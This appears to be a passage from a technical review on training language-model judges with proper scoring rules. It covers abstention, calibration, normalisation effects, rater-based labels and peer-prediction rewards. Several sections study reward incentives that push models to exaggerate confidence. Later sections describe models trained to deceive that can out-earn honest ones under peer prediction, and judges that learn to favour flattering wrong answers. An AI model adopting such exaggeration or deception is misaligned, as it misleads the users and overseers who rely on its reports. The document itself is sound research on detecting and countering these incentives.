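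A pairwise judge would need a higher penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation may cancel the penalty's effect. Suppose the judge in the running example faces a penalty of 3. Its belief of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.75, so it should abstain. If six of its eight samples say "B" and two abstain, the signal for abstaining is −1.73 when B is right and +1.73 when B is wrong. If B is right 70% of the time, the average is −0.69, so training discourages abstention, and a higher penalty wouldn't help. Without the division, the two signals are −0.75 and +2.25, and the average is +0.15, which favours abstention.

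The abstention trap might be weaker for judges. If a model has a 5% chance of answering an open question correctly, six independent attempts all fail 74% of the time, whereas six random guesses between A and B all fail less than 2% of the time. However, a judge may give the same verdict in every sample, even when it is wrong. Its measured success rate on each pair is then 0 or 1, so KARL and TIAR would respond only to whether the verdict matched the label, not to the judge's uncertainty about that pair.

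Bad labels could also make a judge abstain almost every time. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the trained model answered no questions correctly, got 3.6% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The rule had probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so answering would have earned less reward than it should have.

A useful experiment would train copies of one judge on the same labelled pairs with penalties of 1, 3 and 9, each with and without the division, and compare them with a copy trained to report its confidence. The developer should first check that the judge sometimes abstains before training. After training, the developer could make each judge give verdicts on the pairs it had declined, to check whether it had abstained at the intended threshold. With a penalty of 3, for example, a judge that is right on 90% of the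 pairs it declined has abstained too often.

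## Does the choice of scoring rule or training algorithm matter in practice?

All strictly proper scoring rules make reporting the true belief the best strategy, so in theory a developer could use any of them. The common rules seem to give similar results in practice, though a rule that puts nearly all its weight on a narrow range of probabilities does worse. The training algorithm can matter much more. Dividing rewards by their spread within a group, which is a routine step, can teach a model to exaggerate even when its reward is strictly proper. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that forecast events or answer questions, not from judges.

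### Five proper rules on the same forecasts

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast news events. One question was whether US consumer prices would rise at least 4% in the year to March 2026. The model read news summaries from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and gave one probability, much like a judge that reports only the probability that B is better. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and changed only the reward between copies.

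Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which lets the developer choose the range of probabilities where misreports are penalized most heavily. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
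| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so reporting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and the best trained models by about 0.039.

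The differences between most of the rules are too small to trust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the log score and three times with the Brier score, the log-trained models did slightly better even on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models differed from each other by up to 0.0047, more than the gap between the best and fourth-best rules in the table. The log score's advantage in calibration looks more reliable, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066 over the three runs.

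Beta(8,8) gained least, probably because it hardly distinguishes between low probabilities. Its weight is about 3.1 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0025 at 0.1. If a model believes an event has a 10% chance and reports 1%, its expected loss is about one ten-thousandth of what it would be under the Brier score on the same scale. Most of the events didn't happen, so many good forecasts are in this low range. When a program turns a single probability into a verdict, the right-or-wrong reward puts all its weight at 0.5, and Beta(8,8) comes close to that even though it is strictly proper.

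### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also estimated why the forecasts improved, using a statistical model that divides the change in Brier score into bias, information and noise. Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low overall, information is how closely they follow the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes. The table gives each part as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means that training made that part worse.

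| Reward | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Log and Brier training improved the score by almost the same amount, about 9.9%, but Brier training added more information and log training removed more noise. This difference held across the three repeated runs. It could matter to a developer who samples each verdict several times, because combining the samples removes some of the noise anyway. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

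The largest improvement under every scoring rule was a reduction in bias. The untrained forecasts were apparently too high on average, and a developer could probably have fixed much of that by shifting them all down, without any reinforcement learning.

The study covers one model and one set of questions. It used the same settings for all five rules and ran training only once for three of them. Reply lengths also diverged during training, so some of the trained models used far more computation than others. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one and still did worst.

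Rules that favour overconfidence or underconfidence have a clearer effect. The order that Tan and colleagues predicted for their joint rewards also roughly held for two newer small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies were badly formatted.

### What clipping does to extreme reports

The log score has no lower limit, so developers have to set one before training with it. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. This caps the penalty for a confident error at 6.9, before the rewards are rescaled. Turtel and colleagues used the same confidence limits.

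Clipping leaves the rule proper, but not strictly proper beyond the limits. If the upper limit is 99.9%, a model that is 99.95% sure gets the same reward for reporting anything from 99.9% to 100%. This hardly matters for most judges, but it would if a user needed to tell an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

The limit has a larger effect when the scale is coarse. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, where 9 counts as 0.9 and 10 counts as 0.999. By the formula, reporting 10 earns more on average than reporting 9 only if the model is more than 97.8% sure, so a model that is 97% sure should report 9.

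Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. The model wrote its answer first, and training changed only how it then expressed its confidence, so it couldn't earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which weren't part of the training, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, ECE stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

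These results are much better than the AUROC of 0.53 that Damani and colleagues got when they applied the Brier score only to the part after the answer. The two experiments used different models, questions, scoring rules and training algorithms, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible.

Developers also have to choose a reward for replies with no readable probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier study that trained a forecaster on the Brier score, describes a strict version with a penalty of 1 and a soft version with a penalty of 0.25, the same as for reporting 50%. An honest forecaster's average penalty never exceeds 0.25, so it has no reason to write unreadable replies under either version. But a model that reports 95% when it is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.27, so until it learns to be honest, it could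 do slightly better under the soft version by writing nonsense. Turtel and colleagues penalized every unreadable reply at least as much as the worst readable one, and at most 0.27% of their models' test forecasts were unreadable.

### How dividing by the spread rewards exaggeration

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty for errors when a model learns to abstain. It causes a different problem when a model reports probabilities.

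Suppose the judge in the running example gives eight replies about one pair. Four report a probability of 0.7 that B is better, which is accurate, and four report 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score. If B is better, the 0.7 replies get −0.09 and the 0.9 replies get −0.01. If A is better, they get −0.49 and −0.81 respectively. The table shows the training signal for each reply.

| | "0.7", no division | "0.9", no division | "0.7", divided | "0.9", divided |
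|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better (70% of such pairs) | −0.04 | +0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| A is better (30%) | +0.16 | −0.16 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Without the division, a report of 0.9 loses four times as much when A is better as it gains when B is better, so training favours the honest report. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. Training then rewards whichever report was closer to the outcome, and the higher report is closer on 70% of such pairs. The same happens between 0.9 and 0.99, so the judge's reports rise to the top of the scale. Switching to the log score wouldn't help, because the divided signals in this example would be identical.

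Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this both in theory and in training. They approximate the average signal for a report r as

p × (reward if B is better − average reward if B is better) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (reward if A is better − average reward if A is better) / σ₀,

where p is the true probability that B is better, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads of rewards in a group when B or A is better. Once most reports are above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. As the reports become more extreme, the distortion grows.

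The first test used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". The reward was the log score, and the model could report anything from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model learned to report 99% for every category with a chance above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the same algorithm without the division.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments.

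| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Accuracy was about the same in all four cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar distortion for the Brier score but didn't train a model with that score.

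A pairwise judge that reports one probability is fully exposed to this problem, because training scores all its replies about a pair against the same label. It doesn't help that each pair has a fixed right verdict. If the judge can't tell the 70% of similar pairs where B is better from the rest, the outcome looks random to it. The distortion should be weaker for a model that also chooses its answer, because one group can then contain both right and wrong answers, all divided by the same number. (This follows from the formula and isn't an experimental result.)

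Dropping the division is a simple fix, and Turtel and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both trained without it. Their comparisons of scoring rules therefore don't show what would happen with the division.

### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point, also changes which report is best. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in some set of cases, but its reports there start out normally distributed around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the Brier score, multiplying the starting probability of each report by e^(expected reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, gives the best compromise between reward and penalty. The average report is then 0.73 if β is 0.001, 0.83 if it is 0.01 and 0.88 if it is 0.05.

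The penalty easily outweighs the Brier score's incentive for honest reporting because small misreports reduce the reward only slightly. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the best report as dividing β by ten, so a developer who keeps the penalty can compensate by scaling up the reward.

Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out because they wanted the scoring rule alone to determine the incentive. A small penalty may be harmless, though. Bereket and Leskovec gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the models they trained without the division were still well calibrated.

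### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football (NFL) games, and compared it with the betting market. Rewarding each forecast by its Brier score against the actual result made calibration worse. They say this happened because a single result is a very noisy target and because training damaged the model's written reasoning. A lucky forecast can also reinforce the bad reasoning that led to it.

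To reduce the noise, they replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions. If that share is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 always has a penalty of 0 and a forecast of 0.8 always has one of 0.01. With single results, the forecast of 0.8 still does worse by 0.01 on average, but it beats the honest forecast in 70% of games. Using the share should also make dividing by the spread much less dangerous, since the honest forecast gets the best score in every group.

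To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model forecast without it or excluded it from the training update. A 7-billion-parameter model that forecast without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a frontier model without this training. Excluding the reasoning from the update produced a model whose reasoning still supported its forecasts, whereas ordinary training did not.

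A simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Because the reward was a win rate from past games, the model may mostly have learned to reproduce that table. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that some noise remains when the rate comes from a limited number of similar cases. With 100 past games and a true rate of 0.7, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Most judges have no such record, and the nearest equivalent would be several labels for each pair.

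Noisy single outcomes don't always ruin calibration. Turtel and colleagues trained on them with the reasoning included, and every scoring rule they tested reduced expected calibration error (ECE). One possible explanation is that all the plays in a football game share one final result, so a large set of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays.

The improper reward that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2026 also avoids relying on a single outcome. It compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy.

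### Training confidence at intermediate steps

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, reward confidence partway through the reasoning. Their method, RLCM, stops the model at several points, has it answer immediately several times from each, and records how often it is right. A small network estimates the chance of success at each point from the model's internal state. The model's reward is 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus for the confidence margin. This margin is the average estimate at points where at least half the answers were right, minus the average at the other points.

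The margin isn't a proper score. It rises in proportion to the estimates, like the linear reward, so a model that could write its own confidence would score highest by reporting 1 at good points and 0 at bad ones. RLCM avoids this because a separate log score trains the small network, and the main model can affect the estimates only by changing its reasoning so that good and bad points are easier to tell apart.

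Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and compared RLCM with Brier rewards that used the same kind of network. The table gives the average over three sets of competition problems.

| Reward for confidence | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 0.247 | 47.5% |
| Margin, final answer only | 0.150 | 43.7% |
| Brier, intermediate points | 0.112 | 46.4% |
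| Margin, intermediate points (RLCM) | 0.084 | 47.1% |

With the Brier score, moving the reward to intermediate points more than halved ECE. Replacing the Brier score with the margin at those points made a smaller difference.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. They take the joint reward of Damani and colleagues and subtract the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, or the square of the confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. On question sets unlike the training data, this lowered average ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, compared with the joint reward alone. Accuracy was slightly higher.

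However, the extra penalties mean that a model no longer scores best by reporting its true belief. If both penalties have weight λ and the model's chance of being right is p, the best confidence to report in the answer is p / (1 + λp(1 − p)). For a belief of 0.7 and a weight of 1, that is 0.58. The method therefore encourages hedging, which could explain some of the improvement, since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. A comparison with a proper rule that leans towards underconfidence would help to settle this.

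### Getting the Brier gradient by sampling

For models that assign a probability directly to each verdict, the sampling reward described earlier gives, on average, half the gradient of the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* includes a short derivation.

Let pₐ be the probability of verdict a, and let cₐ be 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for a sampled verdict is then cₐ − pₐ, which reinforcement learning multiplies by the gradient of log pₐ. Averaged over the sampled verdicts, the update is

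Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses the identity pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ. The last sum is the Brier score over all the verdicts, so the update lowers it.

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) shows that using the proper score as the reward for the sampled verdict fails. Suppose a fact-checker gives the right verdict a probability of 0.5 and two wrong verdicts 0.4 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 − (cₐ − pₐ)², where cₐ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and pₐ is the verdict's probability, the right verdict earns 0.75 and the wrong ones earn 0.84 and 0.99. Training therefore favours the least likely wrong verdict, because its low probability was a good forecast. With only two verdicts, both always earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

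Training directly on the score, as ConfTuner does for confidence written as text, also avoids the distorted incentives that can come from dividing by the spread of a group of rewards, because it doesn't use such groups.

Both *Narrow Decision Models* and *SanSi* train directly on the sum of the log and Brier scores, which is also strictly proper. *Narrow Decision Models* includes the Brier score because it is bounded, which keeps a few wrong labels from dominating.

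Calibration varied a lot between models even with the same data and score. In the SanSi experiments, average ECE ranged from 0.069 to 0.137 depending on the model and how many times it passed the input through its layers. That range is wider than Turtel and colleagues found among four of their five rules, although the tasks were different. Extra passes made SanSi more accurate, but after the third, its confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

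SanSi also provides one of the few tests on a judge. When the judge's verdicts were the only reward for training another model, that model's share of correct answers rose from 37% to 52%. A judge trained with a proper scoring rule can provide useful rewards, but we would need to compare it with the same judge trained on a right-or-wrong reward to tell how much the scoring rule contributed.

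## Can judges be trained this way when the right verdict is disputed?

Judges can be trained this way if they are scored on how well they predict the votes of a specified group of raters. In the most direct experiment on judges, Brier and log rewards both brought two small models closer to the raters' split of votes, although another language model simulated the raters. A judge trained this way learns its raters' mistakes as well as their good judgment. Other methods score reports against each other and need no labels, but so far researchers have tested them on models that answer questions, not on judges.

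### Why one label per pair is enough

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues train judges to report the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer B to A. If 70% of raters prefer B, the judge should report 0.7, even though each rater only picks A or B.

The Brier reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty for one rater's choice, and an unreadable reply gets 0. The log reward is the log score for that choice, with reported probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999, and an unreadable reply gets about −6.9.

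A judge can learn that raters split 70 to 30 even if each pair has only one vote. If 70% of raters prefer B and the label comes from one rater chosen at random, the label is B with probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 therefore earns the highest expected reward, just as it would with a thousand votes. More votes only make the reward less noisy. But one vote gives almost no information about that particular pair, so the judge has to learn from many pairs with similar features.

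Li and colleagues compared two ways of spending about 50,000 labels. They used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, and trained the same models to imitate the average vote on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward did better. It did worse when trained on the 5,000 pairs than on the 50,000, so much of its advantage seems to come from seeing more varied pairs.

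### Results for two judges

The first column of numbers is the average squared difference between the judge's report and the share of ten votes for B.

| Judge and method | Squared error | Agreement with majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained, reasons first | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B, imitation | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
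| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained, reasons first | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, log reward | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

The Brier reward beat the log reward on every measure here. Li and colleagues suggest that the log score's heavy penalties for extreme errors made training less stable. For Gemma, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than either reward.

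That last result means less than it seems to, because the study measured ECE against the majority vote and left out ties. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 in favour of B on each of a hundred pairs. The majority label is always B, so a judge that correctly reports 0.7 has an ECE of 0.3, while one that reports 1 has an ECE of zero. ECE measured this way can reward judges for overstating how much raters agree. The Brier-trained judges do best on squared error, which is the better test.

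They are still far from accurate. Chance variation in ten votes would give even a perfect judge a squared error of up to 0.025. Subtracting that from Gemma's 0.076 leaves 0.051, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 20 percentage points.

Some of the published examples are also surprisingly extreme. On a pair about treating a rash, where the votes split evenly, the Brier-trained Qwen judge reported 0.75 and the log-trained one reported 0.00. On another pair, where 70% of the votes went to B, they reported 0.99 and 1.00. A few examples can't establish a pattern, but the training method may have contributed. Li and colleagues used GRPO, scoring 32 replies per pair against the same label. GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards, and if they kept that step, it would push reports towards 0 and 1, as Bereket and Leskovec found.

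The clearest improvement was in consistency. When the order of the two answers was reversed, the Brier-trained Qwen judge picked the same winner 90% of the time, up from 64% before training, and Gemma's rate rose from 81% to 89%. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which must have helped.

### The raters were not people

The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played seven personas, including a safety advocate, a champion of concision and an everyday user. The everyday user's vote counted four times as much as each of the others.

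The weights help determine what counts as an accurate report. If the everyday user prefers A and the other six personas prefer B, the target for B is 0.6. With equal weights, it would be 0.86. The same problem arises with human raters, because the developer must decide who belongs to the group before a share of raters means anything. With personas, it is also unclear whether Gemini votes as such people would. Some of the variation between votes may be randomness in Gemini's output rather than a difference between points of view.

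Li and colleagues tested their judges on about 1,000 pairs from PandaLM, a dataset in which three human experts labelled each pair. The Brier-trained judges agreed with the majority on about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But on a measure that gives ties the same weight as wins for A or B, the Gemma judge only matched GPT-4 and the Qwen judge did worse.

This tests only the verdicts. Computing the Brier score of each report against the individual experts' votes would be an easy way to test the probabilities as well, and it fits the study's own argument. A rougher check used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. People preferred the older of two Gemma models 43% of the time, and the closest prediction from a trained judge was 37%.

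Training a judge on matters of taste could also make its factual verdicts less accurate. The Brier-trained Gemma judge scored 46.6% on JudgeBench, where it saw each pair in both orders. That is close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44.6%, and Li and colleagues conclude that performance was maintained. But their comparison leaves out Gemma's score before training, so it can't show whether the training helped or hurt.

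### What a judge learns from flawed labels

A scoring rule rewards the judge for predicting the label, so random errors in the labels shift its best report. A user who knows the error rate can correct for this. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, a report of 0.66 corresponds to a belief of (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7.

Errors that raters share are much worse. Suppose A is correct, B is wrong but flattering, and 60% of raters prefer B. A judge that detects the mistake might report 0.05 for B, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.54 against those raters' votes. Reporting 0.6 has an expected penalty of only 0.24. The rule meant to make the judge honest therefore rewards it for disregarding the mistake, and collecting more votes from the same raters only makes that training signal clearer.

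A calibration test with new labels from those raters would not reveal the problem. Raters would prefer B in about 60% of the pairs where the judge reports 0.6, so the judge would look perfectly calibrated. A developer who cares about correctness needs at least a small set of cases whose answers come from another source, such as a proof, a program's tests or a slower expert review.

A judge can correctly estimate both that 60% of raters would prefer answer B and that B has a 5% chance of being correct. If the judge has only one field for its confidence, it learns to report whichever of the two its training labels record.

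### Telling a split from ignorance

A report of 0.5, like the 0.7 in the running example, can mean either that raters are evenly divided or that the judge doesn't know which answer they would all prefer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judges' uncertainty mainly reflects disagreement among raters, and that capturing the judge's own lack of knowledge may require a distribution over possible splits.

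No reward based on one label per pair can separate these two beliefs, because under both of them the label has a 50% chance of being B. With two labels per pair, a developer could also ask the judge for the probability that two random raters would agree.

| What the judge believes | A random rater prefers B | Two random raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All raters agree, but the judge can't tell on which answer | 0.50 | 1.00 |
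| 70% of raters prefer B | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| All raters agree, and the judge is 70% sure that they prefer B | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If each number earned a Brier reward, the judge would maximize its expected reward by reporting what it believes for both. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't an experimental result. The second number, which reports how much the judge expects raters to agree, would help a user decide what to do when the first is 0.5. If the judge expects agreement, asking one rater will probably settle the matter, but if it expects a split, one more opinion won't.

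Raters who are guessing split evenly, just as raters who disagree can, so the votes alone can make a hard question look contested. Letting raters answer "cannot tell" would help separate hard questions from contested ones.

### Borrowing calibration from questions with answers

Another approach is to calibrate the judge on questions that have an answer key and then use it on questions that don't. The best test so far is Agnihotri and Kapoor's use of such a judge as a training reward, although the judge's developer ran the test and the training used only maths.

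This judge's calibration comes from a correction made after training, not from a scoring-rule reward. The judge writes no text and outputs only a probability that an answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged that probability over both orders of the options, then fitted a two-parameter correction on 1,024 labelled maths answers written by four other models. They froze the correction before using the judge to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

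As a baseline, they used the probabilities that the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model gives to the option letters, with the same prompt and the same kind of correction. Across 25,600 answers from the model being trained, the judge's ECE was 0.074 and the baseline's was 0.141. So the judge's calibration carried over fairly well to a model it had not seen, even as that model changed.

| Reward | Score on MATH500 after training |
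|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary readout | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward barely helped, so the judge's verdicts seem to have caused the improvement. The benefit of better calibration is less certain, because the calibrated judge's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary readout is within the noise and each reward had only one training run. The gap may be small partly because the model's eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups, so the model could learn little from those groups with either reward.

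The correction also failed on the problems where a developer would most want to rely on it, those that the model mostly got wrong. The judge was overconfident on these problems, and correct answers earned 0.73 on average while wrong ones earned 0.41, a much weaker signal than the answer key's 1 and 0.

The correction fitted on maths lowered the judge's ECE on general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. But even among code answers the judge had originally scored above 0.9, only 74% were right. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers cut the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, so a few labels from the new subject are worth having.

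All of these subjects have checkable answers, and a judge can know how often it is right about maths without knowing what people will prefer. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers, the calibrated judge had clearly worse Brier scores than a smaller reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs.

### Scoring reports against other reports

A developer with no labels might score a judge against other judges, most simply by using a second judge's verdict as the label. But if both judges always pick whichever answer comes first, each can predict the other with certainty and get a perfect score without reading either answer. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither judge can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

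Peer prediction methods try to reward information instead of mere agreement. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose ten judges compare A and B, and A contains a subtle error. Four judges notice the error, answer B, and expect 50% of the group to answer B. The other six answer A and expect only 20% of the group to answer B.

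| | Answer B | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Judges giving this answer | 4 | 6 |
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Predicted share (geometric mean) | 28.9% | 66.3% |
| Score for the answer | ln(0.40/0.289) = +0.33 | ln(0.60/0.663) = −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.31 | −0.20 |

B wins although most judges chose A. The prediction gets a log score, measured against a perfect forecast of the group's answers, so the judge does best by predicting honestly.

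The score for the answer rewards honesty for a less obvious reason. A judge that prefers B can treat its own opinion as evidence that B is popular. Judges that prefer A lack this evidence, so the judge that prefers B should expect the group as a whole to underestimate B's popularity, which makes B its best answer. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed.

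The score doesn't depend on whether B is correct. If the four judges had only imagined the error but given the same answers and predictions, their scores would have been the same. The method elicits an honest verdict and an honest forecast of what others will say, but not how likely the judge thinks its verdict is to be right, so a developer who wants that has to get it another way.

### The truth serum as a training reward

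Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train models to answer true-or-false questions without giving in to a user's stated opinion. The "respondents" were 64 replies sampled from one model, so the reward needed no labels.

For SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers gave about the same reduction. But Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size hardly changed on the same test.

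Training can collapse into an uninformative equilibrium, in which all 64 replies give the same answer and predict that agreement with certainty. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that every reward is then 0, so training stops. But replies can still get positive rewards as training moves towards this state, because an answer that is taking over is more common than the replies predict. Two of the researchers' training runs ended with the model giving one answer to almost everything. One run left out the score for predictions. The other used the full reward, and they had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version of that model by hand.

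A model would also receive the same reward as an honest one if it reversed its judgment in every reply and adjusted its predictions to match. Training is unlikely to lead a mostly honest model to do this, because mixtures of honest and reversed answers receive less reward.

The theory doesn't explain the results very well. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as using the full score, although the prediction reward gives no direct reason to prefer either answer. A variant with a stronger guarantee for small groups failed to reduce sycophancy, while one that asks for no predictions did reduce it. Each version was trained only once, so some of this may be chance.

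Judges could be harder to train this way. Samples from one judge share its biases, and if they all favour the first answer, the truth serum can't correct that bias. Using several different judges would help only if their mistakes differ, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that newer judges' mistakes overlap heavily.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a form of peer prediction to free text. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with a second model's answer to the same question. The second model's reward is the change in log probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The reward is zero if the estimate doesn't change.

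If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. In practice, the method needed an expert with only 135 million parameters to recover most of the accuracy a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. That expert also beat an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

Stronger experts did worse. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can often work out the answer alone, so it learns less from the other model.

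The method can also fail when many models deceive in the same way. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models earned more than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still earned more when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were.

The breakdown by subject is discouraging for disputed verdicts. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method is weaker outside science because models' prior beliefs differ more there. If so, peer prediction works worst on the kind of question for which developers lack labels.

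### Judge probabilities in debates

In debate experiments, two copies of a model argue for different answers, or one defends an answer and the other criticises it, and a weaker judge decides. Researchers hope the arguments will help the judge on questions it couldn't settle alone. The probability the judge assigns to an answer often determines the debaters' reward, so a badly calibrated judge also distorts their training.

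In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded each debater with the judge's confidence in its side. They found the stated probabilities of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, too overconfident for this purpose. They trained it to imitate human judgments of earlier debates, then used the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the number it wrote. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters trained on this reward. It showed no such gain when a single model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent.

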